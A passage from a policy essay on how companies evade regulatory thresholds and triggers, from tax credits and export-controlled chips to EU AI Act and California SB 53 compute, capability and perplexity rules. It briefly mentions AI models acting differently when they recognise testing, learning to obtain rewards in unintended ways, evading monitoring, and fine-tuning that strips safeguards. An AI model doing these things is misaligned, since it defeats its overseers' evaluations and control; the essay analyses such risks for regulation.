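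RMI notes that some wind developers delayed construction after their tax credit expired, in the hope that Congress would reinstate it, as it always had. Developers couldn't know how long a lapse would last, so they stopped and restarted their projects around it. Congress may have learned something from each review, but deciding earlier would have avoided the interruptions without giving up the reviews. When Congress renewed the credit in December 2015, it announced the rates for the next four years, so developers could at least plan for the reductions.

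Companies facing a new duty can wait in the same way. Let p be the chance that the government postpones the date, G what a company saves in that case by not having prepared, and H the extra cost of preparing in a hurry, or of complying late, if the date stands. Waiting pays if

p > H / (G + H).

Suppose preparation costs €1 million, hurrying would add €300,000, and a 16-month postponement would save about €130,000 in interest. The company should wait only if it thinks a postponement is at least 70% likely. If it also expects the government to use the delay to weaken the duties, bringing the total saving to €500,000, a 38% chance is enough.

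Each postponement makes the next one seem more likely. European companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money more than a year before they had to, while companies that hadn't prepared lost nothing. Companies also benefited from waiting on the American chip quota of 2025, which the government withdrew two days before they had to comply. If most companies are unprepared as a date approaches, their lack of preparation can become an argument for moving it.

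A postponement can still be justified. The Commission proposed moving the high-risk dates mainly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and enforcing duties without them would have punished companies for the EU's own delay. A government could reduce the problem by linking the start to the publication of the standards from the outset, with a final date in case they are never published. Companies would then know what would move the date, and being unprepared would not help them.

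People can also lose money by expecting a date to hold. Credits that solar developers and car buyers had relied on to last into the 2030s were cut short in 2025, and the developers who had started early because they distrusted the date did better. A company has reason to rush well before any deadline exists if it thinks a benefit may end early, and to wait if it thinks a duty may start late.

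## Relabelling a product to stay outside a rule

A company that can't beat a start date or stay under a threshold may still argue that the rule doesn't cover its product. From 2009 Ford shipped Transit Connect vans to the United States with seats in the back, so that it owed the 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% duty on cargo vans. After the vans cleared customs, Ford took the seats out and sold the vehicles as cargo vans. On a van worth $20,000, the temporary seats saved Ford $4,500 in duty. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the higher duty applied, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

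Reclassification means changing the label, legal form or minor features of an activity so that it no longer counts under a rule. A real change reduces whatever the lawmakers were worried about, whereas the seats Ford added to its imported vans did nothing to reduce imports of cargo vans. A change can be real even if its only motive is to avoid the rule. For example, a carmaker that fits a smaller engine purely to escape a fuel tax still reduces fuel use, which was the purpose of the tax.

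The distinction is harder to apply when a rule measures something only loosely connected to the danger. A developer that gets below California's compute threshold by using a better algorithm hasn't relabelled anything, but its model may be as risky as one above the threshold. Another developer might make its model safer by removing material on dangerous viruses from the training data, yet the model would stay above the threshold.

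*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that the EU AI Act may technically permit but that works against its purpose. Much of this conduct involves some real change, but far less than the rule's drafters assumed.

### Small adjustments to fuel economy

The American gas guzzler tax rises in steps. A carmaker owes nothing on a new car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 on one rated from 21.5 up to 22.5, and more at each lower step, up to $7,700 on one rated below 12.5. Raising a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 therefore saves $1,000 in tax but only about 30 gallons of fuel over 150,000 miles.

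Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers adjusted their fuel-economy ratings precisely enough to land just on the better side of the tax cut-offs. They found the same behaviour around the mandatory fuel-economy labels on new cars. The labels show whole numbers, so a car rated at 29.5 miles per gallon is labelled 30 and one rated at 29.4 is labelled 29. A carmaker can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with different tyres, low-friction oil or a small change to the engine's software.

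These cars did use less fuel, but the improvement was a tenth of the gap between tax steps. The steps also gave carmakers no tax incentive to improve a car from 21.6 to 22.4 miles per gallon. A tax that fell by $100 for each extra tenth of a mile per gallon would reward that improvement and leave no cut-off to aim at.

Carmakers have also changed a vehicle's category. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small family car, with removable rear seats and a flat load floor so that it would count as a light truck. Federal fuel-economy rules averaged each company's trucks separately from its cars, and the PT Cruiser, which was efficient for a truck, raised Chrysler's truck average.

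### Rare diseases and the limit of 200,000 patients

American law rewards companies for developing drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. The company gets a tax credit for a quarter of its clinical trial costs and is exempt from an application fee of more than $4 million. The Food and Drug Administration also won't normally approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease for seven years. A company with a drug for a common disease therefore has reason to describe some of the patients as a separate, smaller group.

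The FDA accepts such a group, which it calls an orphan subset, only if some property of the drug would make it inappropriate for everyone else with the disease. Its regulations give three examples of such properties:

- **Toxicity.** A cancer drug may be too poisonous for anyone who could still take a milder treatment.
- **Mechanism.** Pfizer's crizotinib blocks the protein made by a faulty gene, ALK, that only about 5% of patients with the main type of lung cancer have. The FDA granted it orphan status, although lung cancer as a whole is far too common to qualify.
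- **Previous clinical experience.** Trials may already have shown that the drug doesn't work in the other patients.

A company can't pass this test by studying only severe cases, or only patients over 75, if the drug would also suit other patients.

For years, the FDA treated the childhood form of a common disease as a separate rare disease, so a drug for it could get orphan status. That status also exempted the drug from a law that requires companies to test new medicines on children. A company could get orphan status for ulcerative colitis in children, then win approval for adults without running the children's trials. The FDA stopped granting these designations in 2018.

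A disease can also be rare only temporarily. Gilead obtained orphan status for remdesivir as a COVID-19 treatment on 23 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 50,000 confirmed cases. The FDA counts patients at the time of the request, and a later increase doesn't cancel the status. After public criticism, Gilead asked the FDA to withdraw the status two days after obtaining it.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how often companies gain from artificial subsets. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 of about 450 orphan drugs had first been approved for common conditions. That figure doesn't measure relabelling, because a company that finds a second use for an old drug in a truly rare disease has done what the law rewards.

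### Chips built to fit export limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China if the chips reached both a processing performance of 4,800 (in the units that BIS later called TPP) and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, which matched its A100 in processing but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

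BIS dropped the data-speed test in October 2023. Chips with 4,800 TPP or more then needed a licence, however slowly they exchanged data, and lower limits applied to chips with high performance for their area. Without the area test, buyers could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small ones. For a chip as large as the H100, the effective limit was 2,400 TPP, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 2,368 TPP.

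| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Restricted by the 2022 limits | Restricted by the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". On this view, companies may sell whatever falls within a published limit, and a government that wants to stop all sales of AI chips can ban them. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, took the opposite view in December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

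Nvidia broke no rule, but the chips still weakened the policy. The A800 and H800 were close to pure relabelling. Their slower data exchange does hold back large training runs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 was changed much more, with only 15% of the H100's processing performance. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when a model is answering users' questions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed, though it let sales resume within months.

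Nvidia had a new chip ready within weeks of the first limits, but the regulator, BIS, took a year to close the loophole.

### When an update becomes a new model

An AI developer can change its product faster than a chipmaker can, and it chooses the version number. Under the EU AI Act, a new version number does not make a model new. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run until people stop using it. Orrick points out that any later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model.

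The developer therefore can't restart the compute count by renaming an update. If a model starts with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and a year of further training adds 3 × 10²⁴, the total passes the European threshold of 10²⁵, which is why the guidelines tell developers to keep monitoring it. Treating updates as part of the same model can also help a developer, since updates to a model released before August 2025 would apparently share its temporary exemption.

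A different test applies when another company modifies the model. Let C be the compute used to train the original and M the compute used for the modification. The second company becomes the provider of a new model if

M > C/3.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under the parameter-based method, a modifier that keeps the number of parameters the same reaches a third of the original model's compute by training on a third as much data. For Llama 3, that is about 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $18 million to train on at the chip prices assumed earlier.

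Suppose two companies each modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so that the line is 10²⁵:

- The first trains it on legal documents with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 27% of the original. It has no duties as a model provider.
- The second trains it on scientific data with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40%. It has to document its changes and its new data and have a copyright policy for that data. Because the original was above the systemic-risk threshold, the company also has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's systemic risks.

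The Commission says the second company has heavier duties because the original developer couldn't have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. But small modifications can change the risks too. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to undo its safeguards. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the guidelines say that control of a model's weights may help decide who counts as the modifier in such a case. With a downloadable model, the modifier controls the weights, and a modification this small would still be far below the one-third threshold.

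Several companies could also make a large change one after another. If three unrelated companies each add 30% to the compute used for the model they receive, the final model has used about 2.2 times the original compute, but no company has crossed the threshold. This assumes that each company can treat the version it received as the original.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For a model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the fixed threshold is less than a third of the true one. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to find out the original model's compute.

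The one-third threshold is less certain than one set in the Act itself. The guidelines treat it only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

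Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires a public report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Unlike the Commission, which uses a fraction, California relies on a phrase that the act's list of definitions doesn't include. A developer could avoid a report by releasing ten small updates, each too minor to count, instead of one large one. The state could prevent this by comparing every update with the last version that had a report. If each update raised a model's score on a hacking test by 3 points, the tenth would then count as a 30-point change.

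The vaguer wording makes it harder to stay just outside the rule but also leaves an honest developer unsure whether a monthly update needs a report.

### When use inside the company counts

A developer can use a finished model internally without selling it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If the developer eventually releases the model, the European duties cover its whole life, including the period of internal use, but a model that never leaves the company is a harder case.

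The Hugging Face break-in made this question urgent. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. In response, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published by Lawfare in September, that the EU AI Act may cover models a company never releases, so developers can't assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the law. Andrš considers this especially important for systems that help build their successors.

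The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines say internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that sorts job applications for a developer's Dublin office would meet the second condition.

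Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes another route. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other software. The Act covers systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". According to one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), a developer's own model counts as on the market once it is part of such a system. A lab that builds an unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives it to engineers in Paris could therefore have duties for the model. Pistillo also argues that a company may be a "deployer" if its staff in Europe use an internal system, and that the Act could apply to a system run elsewhere if people in the EU use its output.

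Other parts of the Act support the contrary reading. It applies to models only when a company places them on the market, but it also covers systems that a company merely puts into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, answers "Generally, no" for purely internal use, provided that the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights.

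The two sides agree on the easy cases, as the table shows.

| Internal use of an unreleased model | Does the EU AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Researchers test it before release | Probably not yet |
| It sorts job applications in Dublin | Probably, because it affects people's rights |
| It runs part of a chatbot service sold in Europe | Probably, because the service depends on it |
| Engineers in Paris use it as a coding assistant | Disputed |
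| It does AI research in California and shares the results with staff in Europe | Disputed |

The disputed cases depend largely on the words "essential" and "solely". A lab could say that its internal model only does research. That description is hard to defend if the model also writes most of the code for the lab's next commercial product, but a court would still have to decide whether the product could have existed without the model. Pistillo concedes that the broad reading, which treats internal use as "placing on the market", stretches the ordinary meaning of that phrase and leaves little difference between it and "putting into service".

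An American lab could avoid some of these arguments by denying its European staff access to the model and its output. This would be a minor inconvenience for a company with a small European office, and it would not make the model safer for anyone in Europe. The lab could also keep its strongest model internal permanently and sell smaller models trained on that model's answers.

SB 53 leaves less doubt about internal use, because large developers' safety frameworks must cover it. But a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party (Mayer Brown, 2025), and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company might therefore call 500 early customers testers to avoid reporting. A regulator could check whether those customers pay for the model or use its answers in their own business.

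### Whether a fine-tuned model inherits its compute

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The fine-tuning may take a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the original. Whether SB 53 covers the company then depends on whether its compute total includes what the original developer used.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the act's compute total includes the original training run as well as later changes. That wording favours the view that a modified model inherits the original's compute. But a company that only adjusted somebody else's model could argue that it is not a frontier developer, because it has neither trained a frontier model nor started to train one.

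*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) sets out the practical case for each reading. If a company that fine-tunes a model doesn't inherit the compute used to train it, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight. If it does, the law might cover the holiday-rental company Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough version of Qwen for customer service, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Airbnb might not know that it qualified, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

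The next table compares the possible rules for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ operations, so California's threshold is 10.

| Original compute | Added compute | Over the EU's one-third line? | Over 10 with inheritance? | Over 10 without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.001 | No | Yes | No |
| 9 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |

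The first row is like the Airbnb example. Inheritance would make the company a frontier developer for adding less than 0.01% to the compute. The last row shows the opposite danger, where one company could train a model to just below the threshold and hand it to a second company to finish. Without inheritance, neither would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model used almost twice the threshold. SB 53's revenue test combines affiliates' revenue, but it doesn't combine their compute.

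Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. That would deal with the clearest cases, though a company could then argue about what its business is. Curl expects the California Department of Technology to settle the definition, but Orrick notes that the department can only recommend changes for the legislature to adopt.

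Inheritance would be less of a burden under the EU's approach, which requires a company that modifies a model to document only its own changes and new data. If California did the same, Airbnb's report could cover its customer-service training and refer readers to Alibaba for the rest. That would work only if Alibaba had published the rest, and an American company that fine-tunes a Chinese model can't make the model's developer publish it.

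## Triggers set by what an AI system can do

A law could apply to any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of the compute used to train it. For example, a duty to protect a model's weights from theft could begin once the model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. The duty would cover a small model that gained this ability through a better algorithm, but not a huge model that only forecasts the weather.

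A capability trigger is attractive because it is tied directly to the risk, and lawmakers would not have to revise it each time developers found a new way to improve models. Compute was a better guide to ability when the EU drafted its AI Act than it is now, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of total compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

The difficulty is timing. A developer can calculate a model's compute from its records, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it. Let A(t) be the model's ability at time t, K the threshold, and e the share of the ability that a test brings out. The duty begins on the first test date when

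e × A(t) ≥ K.

Suppose a model scores 50 today and gains 2 points a month through updates, and a duty applies once its measured score reaches 60. The model reaches 60 after five months, and a developer that tests thoroughly every six months finds out in month 6. If its tests bring out only 80% of the model's ability, the measured score is still 59.2 in month 12. The duty then doesn't begin until month 18, a year later than with thorough testing, even though the developer hasn't slowed its work.

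### How a dangerous ability goes unnoticed

Developers cannot reliably predict a model's test result from compute instead of running the test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains part of the reason using multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. A forecast therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

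Tests of dangerous abilities are harder still, because they often involve people. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with a model's help and some without. The result is the difference in their success rates. If 15% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the difference could easily be chance with 40 people in each group, but would be strong evidence that the model helps with 400 in each. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer could run a small trial and truthfully report that it found no significant effect.

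A fixed benchmark leaves less room for this but goes out of date. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, according to Understanding AI. A law with a threshold of 80% would have covered the best models in 2023 and would cover many ordinary ones today. A law with a threshold of 95% might never take effect, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating.

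Capability rules also give developers a reason to prefer low test scores, because high scores bring duties. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that developers will train on the test questions to raise their scores. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whatever the developer intends. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says he expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve.

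### Testing calendars in company frameworks

AI companies encountered the timing problem early, when writing their own safety frameworks. These frameworks typically name dangerous abilities in advance and list the precautions each would require. If a framework did only this, the company could choose when to check for those abilities.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new round of comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better techniques, so twice the compute used twice as efficiently counts as a fourfold rise. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

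Roughly, if E is the effective compute at the last test, the next Anthropic test was due at

min(the day effective compute reaches 4E, last test + 6 months).

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes about seven months to rise fourfold, so the six-month limit is reached first. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the fourfold rise takes about five months and is reached first.

The compute and time conditions each prevent a delay that the other would allow. With only the compute condition, a lab could stop at 3.9 times the old level and improve its model by fine-tuning for years without another test. If the lab only had to test every six months, it could train a model with 20 times the compute and use it for months before testing it. With both conditions, a lab that slows its training to avoid the compute condition must still test after six months.

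These calendars were weak because the companies could change them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval, which the company doubled a year later. Google DeepMind dropped its fixed figures in February 2025 and promised instead to test its most powerful models regularly and to set alert levels that would give warning before a model reached a dangerous ability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around published risk reports, due every three to six months. It also promised further analysis whenever it released a significantly more capable model.

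Anthropic therefore kept a fixed schedule, but for reports rather than a full set of tests. California's SB 53 makes such promises harder to break because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that nobody has to run a trial to obtain. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain their predictions are. If p(1) to p(N) are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

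log-perplexity = −(ln p(1) + … + ln p(N)) / N.

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. Its log-perplexity is about 0.80. Its perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Better models score lower on both measures. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss" and measure it after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning.

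*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The essay gives OpenAI's figures, measured on company code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

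Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted perplexity as the measure for their proposed limits on superintelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin notes that their post did not specify an initial limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty. Pachocki had at least suggested what might allow labs to go beyond a limit, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

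Perplexity has two advantages over compute as a trigger. More efficient algorithms lower a model's perplexity, so a developer can't use them to avoid the trigger, as it can with a compute threshold. Perplexity can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins and long before release. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

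It is hard to predict, however, when a system will cross the threshold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change may be a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small.

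### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. The first is that perplexity does not measure what models learn after pre-training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

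| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Large-scale reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gap. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

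Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the index rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially if labs shifted their effort to whatever the limit didn't cover.

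Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the figure. A developer that shrinks a training run to stay below a compute threshold gives up some of the model's ability. But changes to the training method could worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, so a developer could avoid the limit while sacrificing almost nothing, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. A developer might, for instance, hold back some of the code from pre-training and teach it to the model afterwards.

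Labs could also report different figures without trying to manipulate them, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 60. If one lab's software divides the passage into 80 tokens and the other's divides it into 100, the averages are 0.75 and 0.60, and only the second model has fallen below a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Each lab also tests on its own private code, so a common limit would need a common test text, probably held by an outside body.

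The third objection is that a rule limiting only pre-training gives labs reason to build smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan says this may be "a more dangerous path", because a model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

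Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit, but a weaker one against using it as one of several triggers. Pachocki's proposal is closer to the latter, since his limits would also rest on "other measurements". Kaplan accepts that a low loss indicates at least a certain level of ability. A regulator could therefore use a low loss to trigger a duty, but should not treat a high loss as proof that a model is harmless.

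### Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Kaplan would use three measures alongside loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. The last is closest to the danger that worries both companies, AI improving itself faster than people can supervise it.

Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

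A share of the work is not a measure of speed. Suppose AI does a share s of a project in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI did a share of research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − share). The factor is 1.35 when AI does 26% of the work and 1.56 at 36%, but it doubles from 5 to 10 between 80% and 90%. A trigger set at a low share might therefore take effect long before research sped up much, while one set at 90% could leave very little time to react. The formula gives only a rough idea, because in practice AI also takes time and may do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

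The figure also depends on what counts as leading. A lab near a threshold of 50% could have an employee approve the plan for each project and classify the project as led by a person. It could also count projects instead of hours, if Claude led many small ones. Such changes take less effort than altering the research. The proposed California cap would use the amount of compute devoted to self-improvement. That is probably easier to check against a lab's records, though labs could also dispute what counts as self-improvement.

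Outsiders can't check either figure without access to the lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. They would monitor the research measure, as well as measures of how AI agents are overseen and how compute is used. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings.

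Embedded evaluators could sample projects and ask who chose the question, designed the experiment and interpreted the result. That would be much better evidence than a rating by the lab's own model. But a company can stop inviting evaluators, and has more reason to do so once their findings trigger duties. A legal trigger would need evaluators whom the company could not dismiss, and a definition of leadership fixed before the count began. Past figures would be a poor baseline, since labs produced them when a high share had no legal consequences and might even impress investors.

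### Requiring the test instead of waiting for the result

If duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer may save money by not testing for one. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing an ability that triggers duties costing $40 million. Skipping the test saves $1 million for certain and another $12 million on average. A developer might still test to protect its customers and reputation, but the rule gives it a financial reason not to.

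A legislature can keep developers from gaining by delaying tests if it requires tests on a schedule, whatever the developer expects to find. A regulator can then tell when a test is overdue, even though it can't see the ability the test would have revealed. The result still determines which further precautions apply, but the developer no longer decides when to obtain it.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to follow standardised protocols in carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to run lighter tests at set points in a model's development and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

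A developer could meet every deadline in a testing schedule with trials too small to find anything. The rule would therefore also have to set a minimum standard, such as the number of participants or the effort testers must put into drawing out an ability, and let outsiders repeat some of the tests. That standard would need regular updates, because testers keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do.

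The main objection to a schedule is that it burdens harmless models. If a full test costs $2 million, a company with five models a year would spend $10 million on testing, even if none of them could do anything dangerous. Exempting models that seem harmless would bring back the original problem, because the developer would be judging the result before the test.

Running a cheap automated screen first addresses much of this objection. If the screen costs $100,000 per model and only one of the five models scores high enough to need the full test, the company spends $2.5 million instead of $10 million. The screen will sometimes miss a dangerous model, so the score that leads to a full test should be well below the level that would cause concern.

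How far below depends on the pace of progress. If ability can grow by g a year and tests are I years apart, the margin has to be at least

g × I.

OpenAI's loss figures show how quickly a margin can become too small. At the rate before 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.011 in six months. If a regulator had set its margin at 0.011, progress at the new rate would have used it up in less than four weeks, with five months left until the next test.

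## Combining triggers so that waiting and rushing gain little

A developer can't easily delay a test that falls due after a set rise in compute or a set number of months, whichever comes first. Legislators can combine conditions for other duties too, but the effect depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". Most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer passes both the compute and the revenue threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. If the law joined the two thresholds with "or", a developer would have to stay below both, but the law would also cover high-revenue companies that have never trained a model, such as supermarket chains.

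Most remedies for strategic delay and rushing add an alternative condition to the rule, joined by "or". Each reduces one distortion, but most create a smaller one or give the regulator more work.

### Duties that grow in steps

In the earlier example, duties costing $40 million a year gave a company reason to avoid any revenue between $500 million and $700 million. A legislature could split the duties into ten, each costing $4 million a year, and start them at $500 million, $600 million and so on up to $1.4 billion. The range to avoid above each threshold would shrink to $20 million, and a company could save at most $4 million a year by staying just below a threshold. The first few splits help most, since two steps would cut the range to $100 million, while going from nine steps to ten would narrow it by only about $2 million.

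Audit hours, fees and the number of outside tests can all grow gradually, but a duty to publish a safety framework can't be phased in that way. Steps also give companies more thresholds at which to adjust their figures. With one threshold, the regulator only needs to know whether each company's revenue is above it, but with ten it needs an accurate revenue figure.

### Notice before the threshold

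A state with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could require developers to give notice of any planned training run above half that figure. If a developer gave notice of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and then stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵, the regulator would have the original plan and could ask what had changed. Notice makes avoidance easier to detect, but it reduces the gain from avoidance only if the regulator follows up. The notice requirement creates a second threshold, but few companies would change a training run just to avoid giving notice.

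The regulator has to read the forms, and there may soon be many. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A notice threshold at half that number of operations would cover more models. The unit that evaluates models for the European Commission has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

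### A stock trigger with a backstop date

A backstop date starts a duty even if the company has not reached the milestone. With K as the stock threshold and B as the backstop, the duty starts on

min(the day the total exceeds K, B).

We can compare this design with simpler ones by returning to the firm that uses 2, 4 and 8 units of compute in years 1, 2 and 3. We assume it would then continue at 8 a year. As before, the duty is permanent and costs $40 million a year, so each month's delay saves the firm $3.3 million. Each month's pause costs it $2 million in lost profit.

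| Design | Start on the original plan | How far the firm can move the start | Net gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date at the start of year 3 | 1 January, year 3 | Not at all | None |
| Stock line of 10 | 1 July, year 3 | One month for each month it pauses | $1.3 million a month, with no fixed end |
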